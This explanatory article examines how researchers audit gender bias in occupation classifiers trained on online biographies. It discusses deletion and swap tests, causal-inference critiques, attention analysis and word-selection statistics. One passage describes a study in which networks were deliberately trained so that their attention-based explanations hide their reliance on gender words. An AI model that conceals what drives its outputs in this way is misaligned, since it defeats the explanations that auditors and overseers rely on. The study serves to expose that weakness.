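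Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. The odds of being frisked were about 1.7 times as high for both minority groups as for white pedestrians. An ordinary regression that controlled for every recorded factor reduced this ratio to about 1.2. Those factors included features such as "furtive movements", which correlated with race but were poor predictors of a weapon. Among pedestrians who were equally likely to have a weapon, the ratio was about 2.

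The raw figure of 1.7 was also too low. Among the pedestrians police stopped, an estimated 2.7% of white pedestrians were carrying a weapon, compared with 1.5% of black and 1.7% of Hispanic pedestrians, so on risk alone officers should have frisked white pedestrians more often. An omitted variable can therefore hide a disparity as well as create a false one. The disparities remained after the third step.

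These gaps do not prove intent. The researchers also simulated a population in which race played no direct part in the decision to frisk. The decisions depended on things that differed between groups but had little to do with weapons. The method correctly found that the odds of being frisked were 1.6 and 1.7 times as high for the two minority groups. A classifier could produce an unjustified gap between women in the same way.

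### What a text audit would need

For biographies, the counterpart of risk is how strongly the work a biography describes indicates the occupation, which is harder to estimate. In the police data, finding a weapon gives an independent check on the risk, but everyone who counts towards $r_c$ for surgeons is a surgeon, so their true occupation can't separate strong evidence from weak. Training a model on the full text to estimate the probability that someone is a surgeon wouldn't solve this, because that model would be another occupation classifier and might have the same bias.

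The auditor would first need a separate record of each woman's work. This could be her specialty and the operations she performs, taken from a professional register, or ratings by surgeons who read a summary of her career without personal details. The auditor would then recalculate $r_c$ among women with equally strong evidence. Finally, the auditor would estimate how large an unrecorded difference, such as the type of hospital, would have to be to explain the remaining correlation. By the product rule above, a hidden factor with correlations of 0.3 and −0.3 with the two scores would account for a correlation of −0.09.

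The biographies come with no such record, so an auditor may have to leave the question open. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) describes a test that can give an inconclusive result. In simulations, its findings of discrimination were nearly always correct, but it detected discrimination less often when base rates differed more between the groups.

### Can gender be separated from the work?

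These methods assume that an analyst can hold a person's work fixed and see what gender adds. De-Arteaga and colleagues noticed a difficulty with this. Changing "she" to "he" in a biography does not show what the classifier would have predicted if the person had been a man, because many other things in the biography would have been different too. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann go further. They argue that much of what analysts treat as an effect of gender is part of what gender is. (They use the word "sex", but they mean the social category.)

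They criticize causal diagrams, a method that the computer scientist Judea Pearl made popular. In a diagram of the Berkeley case, one arrow runs from sex to admission and another from sex to choice of department, which in turn affects admission. To isolate the direct effect of sex, the analyst holds the department fixed. This works only if the system is modular, meaning that someone could change one link without changing anything else, including what it means to be a man or a woman.

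Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use Catholicism to show the problem with trying to remove a defining feature from a social category. Belief in the Pope's authority is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, rather than an effect of being Catholic. An employer might consider a Catholic candidate who rejects papal infallibility, but this would not reveal the effect of being Catholic without the Pope, because the employer's idea of a Catholic still includes the Pope. In the same way, they write, "math is a male-y thing". That more men apply to mathematics departments is part of what being a man or a woman currently means, so a calculation for a world without that pattern would be about a different social category.

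They also explain why this matters morally. Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. That would be irrational and unkind, but attached earlobes have no wider social meaning. If society also steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would become a more serious kind of wrong. On this view, sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong because of the same social patterns that are set aside as indirect effects in the diagram.

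On this argument, an auditor who deletes mentions of a husband, a softball team and a specialty from a biography has deleted much of what gender consists of, so no pure gender effect remains to be measured. If the concentration of women in breast surgery is part of what it means to be a woman in surgery, then showing that a classifier responded only to the specialty does not show that it ignored gender. This does not settle whether the classifier is unfair. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that acting on sex is not always wrong, and that a moral theory is needed to determine when it is.

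Weinberger (2023) replies in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that an experiment can change a signal of race without changing race itself. In a well-known experiment from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers otherwise similar résumés with names that people associate with black or white Americans, and the names affected how many applicants got a call back. This experiment makes sense whatever race turns out to be, because it changed only the signal. Weinberger accepts that race may be socially constructed and that deciding what counts as a signal of it is partly a moral question.

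An auditor of biographies can take the same approach by first finding out which words move the score, then arguing separately about whether they should. This works well for "husband", which is very informative about gender and almost uninformative about surgery, but less well for "breast", which is informative about both. Weinberger also limits his defence mainly to cases where a person or institution detects someone's race, and treats discrimination through indirect proxies as more complicated. A classifier trained without names or pronouns is closer to the proxy case.

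Many researchers in causal inference treat the effect of race as the effect of perceived race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) challenge this view in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*. On either view, an audit can still determine which words change the score.

### Chance, faulty measurement and how to tell the explanations apart

Some of the association could be due to chance. An individual $r_c$ is unreliable when an occupation has few women, and a correlation across occupations is computed from only 28 points. Chance is unlikely to explain a ρ of 0.85, but it could more plausibly explain part of the 0.46 that Cheng and colleagues found with BERT.

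The norm scorer could also be measuring something other than gendered language. Parasurama and Sedoc (2022), in *Gendered Language in Resumes and its Implications for Algorithmic Bias in Hiring*, trained models to predict gender from 709,000 résumés from IT firms. How well a word predicted gender had little correlation with how masculine or feminine its embedding was, so a model can predict gender well without measuring femininity.

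Several of these explanations could be true at once, but each predicts something that the others do not:

| Explanation | Observation that would single it out |
|---|---|
| Gender norms | Changing only the gendered wording of a biography, and no fact about the job, moves the score towards the majority's norms |
| Job content | The association reappears in new samples but vanishes among women who do the same kind of work |
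| Chance | The association fails to reappear in a new sample, even with the same classifier and norm scorer |
| Faulty measurement | The association persists among women who do the same kind of work but vanishes when human readers, instead of the norm scorer, judge how feminine each biography is |

The table has no row for Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection because the objection concerns what an auditor may conclude from such observations. Even clear evidence that job content explains the association would not settle whether a classifier should give women in one specialty lower scores than women in another.

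## Does the effect survive deleting names, pronouns and titles?

An occupation classifier may use words such as "she" and "Nancy" as evidence, which would be enough to explain its bias without gender norms or specialties. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this in 2019 by training each of their three classifiers twice, once on the full biographies and once on biographies without explicit gender words. They deleted the person's first name and the words "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "Mr", "Mrs" and "Ms". They kept surnames and words such as "husband", "mother" and "women".

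They measured how deleting the words changed the gender gap in true positive rate. The norm score did not exist yet. If the classifiers had relied only on the deleted words, the gap should have disappeared.

### How much the gap shrank

The gap remained, and it still followed the share of women in each occupation:

| Classifier | Correlation between gap and share of women, full text | After deletion |
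|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Squaring these correlations gives the proportion of the variation in the gap associated with the share of women. This was 67% to 74% before deletion and 50% to 55% afterwards. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, so the deleted words were hardly necessary for classification.

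The correlation doesn't show how large the gaps are, but Romanov and colleagues measured them with their own word-based classifier. Deletion reduced the root mean square gap by 36%, from 0.173 to 0.111, and the largest gap in any occupation from 0.511 to 0.385. The average true positive rate across occupations barely changed, from 0.788 to 0.785, and the corresponding gap between white and non-white people, whose race the researchers inferred from names, fell only from 0.051 to 0.049. This suggests that deletion removed something specific to gender rather than just making the classifier more even in general. Sampling noise tends to inflate the root mean square gap, so it may account for part of the remaining 0.111, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.385.

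Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, repeated the test with RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT, and got a similar result. They trained each version of the model ten times from different random starting points, and they also deleted "husband" and "wife". Deleting the words lowered the correlation from 0.763 to 0.704. The drop was statistically significant but no larger than the typical variation between training runs, about 0.07. The average gap per occupation fell from 8.5 to 7.2 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 86.1% to 85.1%.

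A different change to the training data did much more. When Orgad and colleagues left the words in but trained on equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, the correlation fell to 0.319 and the average gap to 5.7 points, with no loss of accuracy. The imbalance in the training data therefore seems to matter more for the gap than the explicit gender words do. (The association among women is different: balancing the data hardly changed ρ in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.)

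### Gender information in the remaining text

If women and men in the same occupation wrote biographies that differed only in names, pronouns and titles, deleting those words would leave a classifier no way to tell the groups apart, so it would recognise the occupation equally often for both. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether other differences remained by training separate models to guess gender from the shortened text.

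To keep the models from inferring gender from occupation, they drew 1,000 biographies of women and 1,000 of men from every occupation with at least that many of each in the training data. This left 21 of the 28 occupations and 42,000 biographies. They balanced the test data in the same way, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model based on word counts identified gender correctly 65.5% of the time, and the recurrent network 68.2%.

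De-Arteaga and colleagues compare deletion to the curtain that some orchestras use in auditions. The jury can't see the candidates but can still hear their shoes, so orchestras also roll out a carpet or ask candidates to take their shoes off. In the biographies, so many of the remaining words had some correlation with gender that the researchers considered it unfeasible to delete them all.

Later attempts to go further had limited success. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* removed names and pronouns from letters of recommendation, then subtler cues such as "emotional" and "humanitarian", which were more typical of letters about women. Retrained models lost at most 5.5% in accuracy and still did better than chance. Deletion did work on the résumés that Tan and colleagues used. Without the added hobbies, activities and volunteering, language models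 could barely infer gender (an F1 score of 0.47). Activities alone raised the score to 0.77, and all the markers together raised it to 0.98. But the researchers had added the gendered content themselves, so they knew exactly what to remove.

Researchers can also replace words instead of deleting them, which keeps the sentences intact. In *TaCo*, Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) made Bios-neutral, a version of the biographies that changes every first name to "Sam" and replaces gendered words with substitutes from a dictionary. RoBERTa predicted gender with 99% accuracy from the original biographies and 90% from Bios-neutral.

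The 90% is not directly comparable with the 68.2% from 2019 because the two figures have different baselines. Jourdan and colleagues did not balance the occupations, so someone who knew only a person's occupation could guess the gender correctly 62% of the time. RoBERTa is also a stronger model than the 2019 network. Some of its accuracy may come from gaps in the replacement procedure, which recognises first names from a fixed list and would miss unusual ones.

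A model can encode gender without using it to make predictions. Orgad and colleagues measured how easily a simple second model could recover gender from RoBERTa's internal representation of a biography, with higher scores meaning easier recovery. Deletion lowered the score from 4.1 to 1.7, a much larger change than it made to the gap. Training on balanced data greatly reduced the gap but lowered the score only to 3.6. When the researchers then retrained only this model's final layer on the original, unbalanced biographies, the correlation went back up from 0.32 to 0.70, because the internal representation still contained gender information that the balanced final layer had made little use of.

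### Swapping the words

De-Arteaga and colleagues also tested how much the classifiers trained with explicit gender words relied on them. They removed first names from the test biographies and swapped the other gender words for their counterparts, so that "she" became "he" and "Mr" became "Ms". This changed the predicted occupation for 5.5% of biographies when the classifier used word counts, 12.2% when it used averaged embeddings and 4.6% when it was a recurrent network. Depending on the classifier, that is between about 4,600 and 12,100 people in the test set.

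The word-count classifier misclassified some women but predicted their occupations correctly once their biographies used "he". The most prominent corrections were from model to rapper, teacher to pastor, professor to software engineer, professor to surgeon, and physician to surgeon. For men whose biographies were changed to use "she", the most prominent corrections included attorney to paralegal and architect to interior designer.

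Everything about the person's work stays the same in this test, so specialisation can't explain the changes in predictions. Some of the changes may come from removing the first name rather than from the swap, because the researchers did both at once. The result is good evidence that explicit gender words affect some predictions, but it doesn't estimate the total effect of gender because, as De-Arteaga and colleagues stress, they changed the pronouns and not the person. The swap also involves only words that the deletion test removes, so it can't show what causes the gap that remains after deletion.

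### Do "women", "husband" and "mother" take over?

To find out what the classifiers used instead, De-Arteaga and colleagues looked inside the recurrent network. It represents a biography as a weighted average of its words:

$$x = \alpha_1 h_1 + \alpha_2 h_2 + \dots + \alpha_T h_T$$

Here $h_t$ is the network's representation of word $t$ in its context, and $\alpha_t$ is that word's attention weight. The weights add up to 1. The researchers assumed that words with large weights were the most predictive.

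The researchers added up the attention that each word received in the network that predicted gender from the shortened biographies. The words "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female" consistently received the most, in that order. The researchers then compared two occupation classifiers, one trained with explicit gender words and one without. The classifier trained without them gave more attention to "women" in every occupation, and the other four words showed a similar pattern. The researchers concluded that these words act as proxies when the pronouns are gone.

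This is plausible, and it fits the calculation in which "husband" acquires a weight because the occupations have unequal numbers of women and men. But attention weights must add up to 1, so removing some words automatically raises the weights of others, which weakens the comparison. Suppose "she" has a weight of 0.20 and "women" has 0.08. If "she" is deleted and nothing else changes, the weight of "women" rises to 0.08/0.80, or 0.10. This is a 25% increase, even though the network processes the word exactly as before.

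Attention can also be a poor guide to what a model uses. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, using the same biographies and a simpler task, telling surgeons from other physicians. They discarded nine in ten of the women surgeons and men physicians so that gender would strongly predict occupation. A recurrent network put about half of its attention on gender words, yet its accuracy was 96.4% with those words and 93.3% without them.

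The researchers then trained the network again with a penalty for attention to gender words:

$$\text{penalty} = -\lambda \log(1 - \text{total attention on gender words})$$

The penalty is zero when the gender words get no attention and grows without limit as their share of attention approaches 100%. With $\lambda = 1$, their share fell below 0.01%, but accuracy was 96.7%. The network could hardly have been that accurate without using gender. Three graduate students looked at 50 predictions from each network, with each word highlighted according to the attention it received. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the original network's predictions and none of the retrained network's.

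A recurrent network can do this because it passes information between neighbouring words before it applies attention. The representation at the position of "practices" may already encode that the previous word was "she". In another task, identifying gender from pronouns, Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on the pronouns to zero after training, and the network was still right more than 99% of the time.

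They had deliberately trained their networks to hide which words they used. De-Arteaga and colleagues had not done this, so the experiment doesn't show that the 2019 conclusion is wrong. It does show that the attention on a word can be very different from the word's effect on the prediction. Deleting the word and measuring the result again is a more direct test. Orgad and colleagues deleted "husband" and "wife", along with the names and pronouns, and most of the gap remained, so those two words can account for only a small part of it, at least in RoBERTa.

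In another result from 2019, the network trained without explicit gender words gave "she" in a test biography more attention than the network trained with them did. The researchers' explanation is that word embeddings already contain information about "she" from other text. A company that deletes pronouns from its training data would therefore also have to delete them from the biographies it later classifies.

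### Anonymised résumés from language models

In all these biographies, women and men may differ in their work as well as in how they write about it. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, removed the difference in work by having language models write the résumés. They took 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company, which listed people's skills, experience and preferences, and combined each with 40 names. There were ten names each for German women, German men, Turkish women and Turkish men. Each model wrote 1,200 résumés in German, with the same 30 sets of qualifications for every name. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three sizes of Qwen 3, all small and well behind the best systems of late 2026.

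The researchers then anonymised the résumés. They deleted the section with personal details and any other mention of the name, and neutralised gendered job titles, which are common in German. "Beraterin" (a woman consultant) became "Berater", and "Kaufmann" and "Kauffrau" (salesman and saleswoman) both became "Kauf-mann/-frau". They trained a logistic regression to predict from the remaining words whether the original name was a woman's or a man's. They tested it on résumés from profiles left out of training and repeated this with 30 different splits of the data.

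| Model that wrote the résumés | Accuracy in guessing gender | Accuracy in guessing German or Turkish name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 52.1% |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 67.0% | 50.0% |

Guessing at random would give 50% in both columns. For GPT-4o-mini's résumés, the regression needed only about five words on average. The most reliable word was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral term for a specialist, which predicted a woman's name for all three models in all 30 runs. The merged form "Fach-mann/-frau" predicted a man's name in GPT-4o-mini's résumés, as did "Profi" in Gemini's.

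Neutralising can fail if it merges too few words. If a model writes "Fachmann" for men but mostly "Fachkraft" for women, merging "Fachmann" with the rarely used "Fachfrau" hides very little. Merging all three words would have worked better. This pattern also means that some of the leak comes from German grammatical gender and may not occur in English. Leininger and colleagues found no consistent difference in the use of words for stereotypically masculine traits, such as ambition, or feminine ones, such as warmth.

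The study shows that carefully anonymised text can still reveal gender when women and men have the same qualifications. The match is imperfect because the prompt told the models to fill in missing details realistically, so they could have invented different careers for women and men. However, the words that revealed gender most reliably were not facts about a career. The researchers also caution that recoverable gender is not evidence of discrimination, which would depend on how a screening system used it, and they did not test such a system.

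### Which explanations remain

The deletion test shows that the gap doesn't come only from explicit gender words. These words account for part of it, about a third in Romanov and colleagues' word-based classifier when the gap is measured by root mean square. Chance is unlikely to explain the rest, because all three classifiers had correlations above 0.7 after deletion, and the significance threshold for 28 occupations is about 0.37. A faulty norm scorer can't explain the gap either, because the gap doesn't depend on one.

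The test is less informative about the association among women in the same job. Nearly every woman's biography contains "she". In a word-count classifier, a word that all women share shifts their scores in the same direction without changing their order, so it can't produce a correlation within an occupation. First names could, because some are more typically feminine than others, and deleting them rules that out. A faulty norm scorer could still produce the correlation, and so could chance in an occupation with few women.

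Neither result separates the effect of gender norms from that of job content. Deleting names, pronouns and titles leaves both "husband" and "breast surgery" in the text, so a gap would remain whether women surgeons lose out because of how they describe themselves or because of the operations they perform.

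## Does the effect survive deleting words about the job?

"Computer" is reasonable evidence that someone is a software engineer. In the norm scorer that Cheng and colleagues trained, it is also a slightly masculine word, with a weight of 0.124 out of a maximum of 1. A woman who writes a lot about computers therefore tends to get a lower norm score and a higher software engineer score. This pushes the within-occupation correlation, $r_c$, below zero, even though the classifier isn't wrong to use the word. Giving women and men equal total weight within each occupation doesn't prevent this, because men in the occupation may still mention computers more often than women.

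As their main robustness check, the researchers trained a new norm scorer for each of the 28 occupations, leaving out the words typical of that occupation. If the original association arose only because the norm score partly measured the job, it should disappear with the new scorers.

### Choosing the words

A word is task-relevant to an occupation if people in that occupation use it significantly more often than people in other occupations, among women and among men separately. The procedure has five steps:

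1. For each word and each occupation, run a chi-squared test that compares women in the occupation with other women.
2. Run a second test that compares men in the occupation with other men.
3. Adjust the results for the large number of tests, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.
4. Label the word task-relevant if it is over-represented in both comparisons.
5. Train a norm scorer on the remaining words and recalculate $r_c$ for the occupation. The 28 new values give a new cross-occupation correlation, ρ.

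Comparing women only with women prevents words like "husband" from counting as job words. Suppose again that 5% of women in every job mention a husband and no men do. Nurses as a group would mention husbands more often than other people because most nurses are women. But women nurses would mention them as often as other women, so the word would stay in the norm scorer.

A chi-squared test compares the counts in the data with the counts we would expect if the word had nothing to do with the occupation. Suppose the data include 10,000 women professors and 90,000 other women, and that 2.4% of the professors and 2.0% of the others use the word "garden". Overall, 2.04% of the women use it, which gives the expected counts:

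| | Use "garden" | Expected | Don't use it | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 240 | 204 | 9,760 | 9,796 |
| Other women | 1,800 | 1,836 | 88,200 | 88,164 |

For each of the four groups, the test squares the difference between the observed count $O$ and the expected count $E$, divides by $E$, and adds up the results:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E} = \frac{36^2}{204} + \frac{36^2}{1836} + \frac{36^2}{9796} + \frac{36^2}{88164} = 7.2$$

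If the word were unrelated to being a professor, a value this large would occur by chance about 0.7% of the time (p = 0.007).

That looks convincing for a single word, but the biographies contain tens of thousands of different words. Among 10,000 words with no connection to an occupation, about 500 would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, but this is so strict that it would miss many real job words.

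The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among the words that pass. Cheng and colleagues set this rate at 5%. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one in position $k$ out of $m$ a limit of $0.05 \times k/m$. It then finds the last p-value that is within its limit, and counts that one and all the smaller ones as significant. Here is how it works with five invented p-values for software engineers:

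| Word | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| computer | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| systems | 0.023 | 0.02 | No | Yes |
| remote | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| coffee | 0.046 | 0.04 | No | No |
| piano | 0.600 | 0.05 | No | No |

The last word within its limit is "remote", so the first three words count as significant, including "systems", even though it exceeded its own limit. "Coffee" doesn't count, although it would pass an ordinary test at the 5% level. With the Bonferroni correction, the limit would be 0.01 for every word and only "computer" would pass.

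### What the new scorers had left

About 40% of the words remained for each occupation. Scorers trained on the remaining words predicted the pronoun correctly for 61% of biographies on average, compared with 68% for the original scorer. Since guessing would be right 50% of the time, the deletion removed about two-fifths of the original scorer's advantage over chance. The average rank correlation with the students' ratings of 600 words fell from 0.68 to 0.58. Both measures varied little between occupations (a standard deviation of 0.04 in each case).

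The new scorers therefore still classify words by gender much as people do. They are also less accurate, which can by itself shrink any correlation calculated from their output.

Deleting 60% of the words is surprising if the rule selects only words that are over-represented in an occupation, because the average word would have to be over-represented in about 17 of the 28 occupations. An early version of the paper describes a broader rule, which selects words that are either significantly more frequent or significantly less frequent in an occupation. That rule would more easily explain the 60%. If the researchers used it, the new scorers also lost words that are unusually rare in an occupation.

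### Before and after

The table gives ρ for all 13 pairs of text representation and fairness intervention. One star marks a p-value below 0.05, and two stars mark a p-value below 0.01.

| Text representation | Intervention | ρ with all words in the scorer | ρ without task-relevant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Reweighting | 0.79** | 0.44* |
| Word counts | Separate thresholds | 0.80** | 0.52** |
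| Word counts | Separate classifiers | 0.78** | 0.26 |
| Word counts | Name penalty | 0.74** | 0.46 |
| Word counts | Adversarial training | 0.41* | 0.04 |
| Averaged embeddings | Reweighting | 0.77** | 0.32 |
| Averaged embeddings | Separate thresholds | 0.85** | 0.60** |
| Averaged embeddings | Separate classifiers | 0.82** | 0.43* |
| Averaged embeddings | Reductions | 0.59** | 0.06 |
| Averaged embeddings | Adversarial training | 0.55** | 0.13 |
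| BERT | Reweighting | 0.46* | 0.08 |
| BERT | Separate thresholds | 0.46* | −0.04 |
| BERT | Separate classifiers | 0.48* | −0.05 |

Deleting words about the job lowered all 13 values, by between 0.25 and 0.53, and the average dropped from 0.65 to 0.25. The researchers marked all 13 as significant before the deletion and only four afterwards.

The correct number afterwards is probably five. The 0.46 for the name penalty has no star in either the early or the later preprint, but the 0.43 and 0.44 in the same column have stars, as does BERT's 0.46 in the column before. All of these values come from 28 occupations, so a correlation of 0.46 should have a p-value of about 0.014, and the missing star is a mistake unless the 0.46 is a misprint.

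Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the values are smaller but write that "we find the same trends". They conclude that their measure captures gender norms beyond the words relevant to an occupation. They are right about the order of the 13 classifiers, which hardly changed. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.85. With word counts and averaged embeddings, separate thresholds still have the highest ρ, and $r_c$ still tends to be more negative in occupations with more men.

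The rows with separate thresholds are the best guide to an ordinary classifier, because setting separate thresholds leaves ρ unchanged. In these rows, deleting the words at least halved the proportion of the variation in the ranking of $r_c$ that is associated with the share of women (ρ squared). It fell from 64% to 27% for word counts, from 72% to 36% for averaged embeddings, and from 21% to almost nothing for BERT.

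For BERT, the check does not support the claim that the association extends beyond job words. All three values are close to zero, and two are slightly negative. BERT started from a lower ρ, and 28 occupations are too few to rule out a modest remaining association. But BERT is also the most advanced of the three models and the closest to those in use today, so its results deserve more weight than their share of the rows, three out of thirteen. No study appears to have repeated the check on newer language models.

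### Job words that escape deletion

The check compares each occupation with the others, but the specialisation explanation is about differences within an occupation. A word that doesn't help tell surgeons from other people can still be very good at telling one kind of surgeon from another.

Suppose "sports" is about as common in surgeons' biographies as in everyone else's, but orthopaedic surgeons use it eight times as often as breast surgeons because many treat athletes. The chi-squared test shows no difference between surgeons and other people, so the word stays in the norm scorer. "Sports" probably has a masculine weight, since men may mention sports more often in many jobs. Female orthopaedic surgeons will then still get lower norm scores than female breast surgeons, even with "knee" and "breast" deleted.

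The resulting correlation could be small. If orthopaedic surgery had a correlation of −0.2 with the new norm score and 0.4 with the surgeon score, and the two scores were otherwise unrelated, $r_c$ would be −0.08. But ρ depends only on the order of the 28 correlations, so a set of small correlations like this one could still produce a high ρ.

The test also misses some job-related words because it requires a word to be over-represented among both women and men. Suppose 300 of 4,000 women nurses mention midwifery, compared with one in 500 other women, while only one of 400 men who are nurses mentions it, compared with one in 1,000 other men. The evidence among women is overwhelming, but one mention among men is too few to show a connection, since we would expect 0.4 mentions even if there were none. "Midwifery" therefore counts as irrelevant to nursing, so it stays in the scorer and raises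 the norm scores of women who probably also have high nurse scores. The test is most likely to miss specialties that almost everyone of one gender avoids, which are also where job content and gender are hardest to separate.

The size of the occupation also matters. If the percentages in the "garden" example stay the same but there is only a tenth of the data (24 of 1,000 professors and 180 of 9,000 other women), the chi-squared value falls from 7.2 to 0.72 and the p-value rises to 0.40. The data include 1,406 rappers and 118,400 professors, so a rare word about rapping is more likely to stay in the scorer than an equally distinctive word about university teaching.

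### Words deleted without good reason

Conversely, a word can pass the test without having much to do with the job. In the "garden" example, female professors and other women differ by four biographies in every thousand. If men showed a similar difference, the check could delete "garden", even though it would be odd to call it an academic word.

Kilgarriff (2005), in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, explains why this happens so easily. People don't choose words at random, so the assumption that two groups of texts use a word equally often is never exactly true, and with enough data a test will almost always detect the difference. A significant result shows that there is some difference, however arbitrary its cause, but not that the word is useful for identifying the occupation. Requiring a minimum difference, for example that a word be at least 1.5 times as common in the occupation,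 would keep "garden" in the scorer and still remove "computer".

Very common words are especially likely to be significant because their counts are large. Many of them have more to do with how people write than with their jobs, so deleting them could remove some of the gendered style that the scorer is supposed to measure.

The researchers added to the problem by counting how many times a word occurs, whereas the "garden" example counts the biographies that contain it. A chi-squared test on occurrences treats each one as independent evidence, but someone who has used an unusual word once is much more likely to use it again.

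*Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) gives an extreme example from 409 works of British fiction. The name "Matilda" occurs 408 times in the texts by men, all in a single text, and 169 times in the texts by women, in four texts. A chi-squared test gives a p-value below 0.0001, which would seem to show that male novelists prefer the name, but a bootstrap test that resamples whole texts gives a p-value of 0.78.

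In *Inadequacy of the chi-squared test to examine vocabulary differences between corpora*, Bestgen measured how often such false alarms occur. He pooled collections of texts from five English-speaking countries and randomly divided them into five new collections, so that only chance could make the collections differ. He did this 10,000 times. The significance threshold was about two in a billion, strict enough that only about ten of the 10,000 rounds should have contained any significant words, but every round contained some, with an average of 577.

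The problem should be much milder for biographies. Half of them have 72 tokens or fewer, so no biography of ordinary length can contain a word 408 times. But a short biography of a violinist can mention the violin three times. If everyone who used a rare word used it three times, the counts and the chi-squared value would triple without any new information. A chi-squared value of 2 (p = 0.16) would become 6 (p = 0.014). Biographies from the same website may also share stock phrases, which would have a similar effect.

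A simple remedy is to count how many biographies contain a word instead of how many times the word occurs. Lijffijt and colleagues recommend tests that treat each text as one observation. Another option is a permutation test, which shuffles whole texts between the groups. Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing keyness using permutation tests*, offers an efficient way to run this test for many words.

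Deleting too many words leaves the scorer with less gendered language, which makes ρ fall further than it should, while missing some job words keeps ρ too high. The published values don't show which error is larger.

### Choosing a different error rate

Cheng and colleagues discuss the same trade-off when they explain their choice of a 5% false discovery rate. The scorer has too few words left to measure gender norms if the procedure labels too many task-relevant, and it still measures the job if the procedure labels too few. They gave priority to avoiding the second mistake and accepted that they would delete some words unnecessarily.

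At a false discovery rate of 5%, if about 60% of the words pass, the Benjamini–Hochberg limit is roughly 60% of 0.05, or 0.03, so "garden", with a p-value of 0.007, would be deleted. At a rate of 1%, the limit would be about 0.006 if the same share of words passed, so "garden" would stay in the scorer, along with some real job words that have weak evidence. The scorer would probably be more accurate and ρ higher, but it would be harder to argue that the remaining association had nothing to do with the job. A rate of 20% would have the opposite effects.

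A very strict threshold misses real differences. When Bestgen raised his threshold until false alarms occurred only at the intended rate, the number of significant words in the real collections fell from 1,070 to 31. Spellings such as "center" and "color" no longer counted as typical of American English.

The early version of the Social Norm Bias paper describes a 1% significance level for each word and mentions no correction for the number of tests. This implies a p-value limit of 0.01, compared with about 0.03 under the later rule. Yet the 11 values of ρ after deletion are the same in both versions to two decimal places. Two different rules would normally select somewhat different words, so the researchers may have revised the description without running a new analysis. The match is therefore poor evidence that the choice of rule makes no difference. Recalculating ρ at rates of 1%, 5% and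 20% would test this directly.

### Deleting words from the scorer or from the classifier

The check removes task-relevant words only from the norm scorer. The occupation classifier is unchanged, and its input still includes "computer", "knee" and "husband". The 2019 test by De-Arteaga and colleagues instead removed names, pronouns and titles from the classifier's input, so a smaller gender gap was evidence that the classifier had been using those words. Here the classifier's scores don't change, so a smaller ρ shows only that the new norm score is less closely related to them.

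For the same reason, a ρ that survives deletion doesn't show that the classifier uses any of the remaining gendered words. The classifier might rely entirely on "knee", while the norm scorer relies on "sports". The two words tend to occur in the same biographies, so the scores would be correlated even if the classifier gave "sports" no weight.

An auditor could separate these possibilities by also changing what the classifier reads:

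| | Norm scorer reads all words | Norm scorer reads only task-irrelevant words |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier reads all words** | Original result | Robustness check |
| **Classifier reads only task-relevant words** | Not tested | Not tested |

Cheng and colleagues report only the two upper combinations. In the bottom-right combination, the two models would share no words, so any association would have to come from words that tend to occur in the same biographies. For averaged embeddings, ρ in the robustness check was 0.60. If ρ stayed near that value when the classifier was given only task-relevant words, the classifier's use of other gendered words could not be the main cause of the association, but those words would be the likely cause if ρ fell to zero.

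Even this comparison would depend on treating task-relevant words as legitimate evidence. Nurses of both genders may describe themselves as "caring" more often than other people do, which would make the word task-relevant. Many people also associate it with women. A nurse who leaves it out may be just as good at the job, but if the classifier gave her a lower score for that, the check would attribute the lower score to job content.

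## What a smaller effect after deletion proves

When Cheng and colleagues deleted words about the job from the norm scorer, the average cross-occupation correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.25. The drop suggests that those words had produced much of the association, but deleting any large set of words can also disrupt a model's predictions or make its scores noisier, and either could change the result even if the chosen words weren't special. An unchanged result is ambiguous too, because other words may carry the same information.

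### Two words with the same signal

In the earlier example, "husband" had a weight of about −1.2 in the surgeon classifier and lowered a woman's score from 0.80 to about 0.54. Now suppose that every woman who mentions her husband also calls herself a mother, and that nobody else uses either word. The two words always occur together, so a typical logistic regression, which penalizes large weights, splits the weight evenly between them, about −0.6 each.

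The result of deleting them depends on whether the auditor keeps the same classifier or trains a new one on the shortened biographies:

| Deleted words | Her score from the same classifier | Her score from a retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| "Husband" | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| "Mother" | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 |

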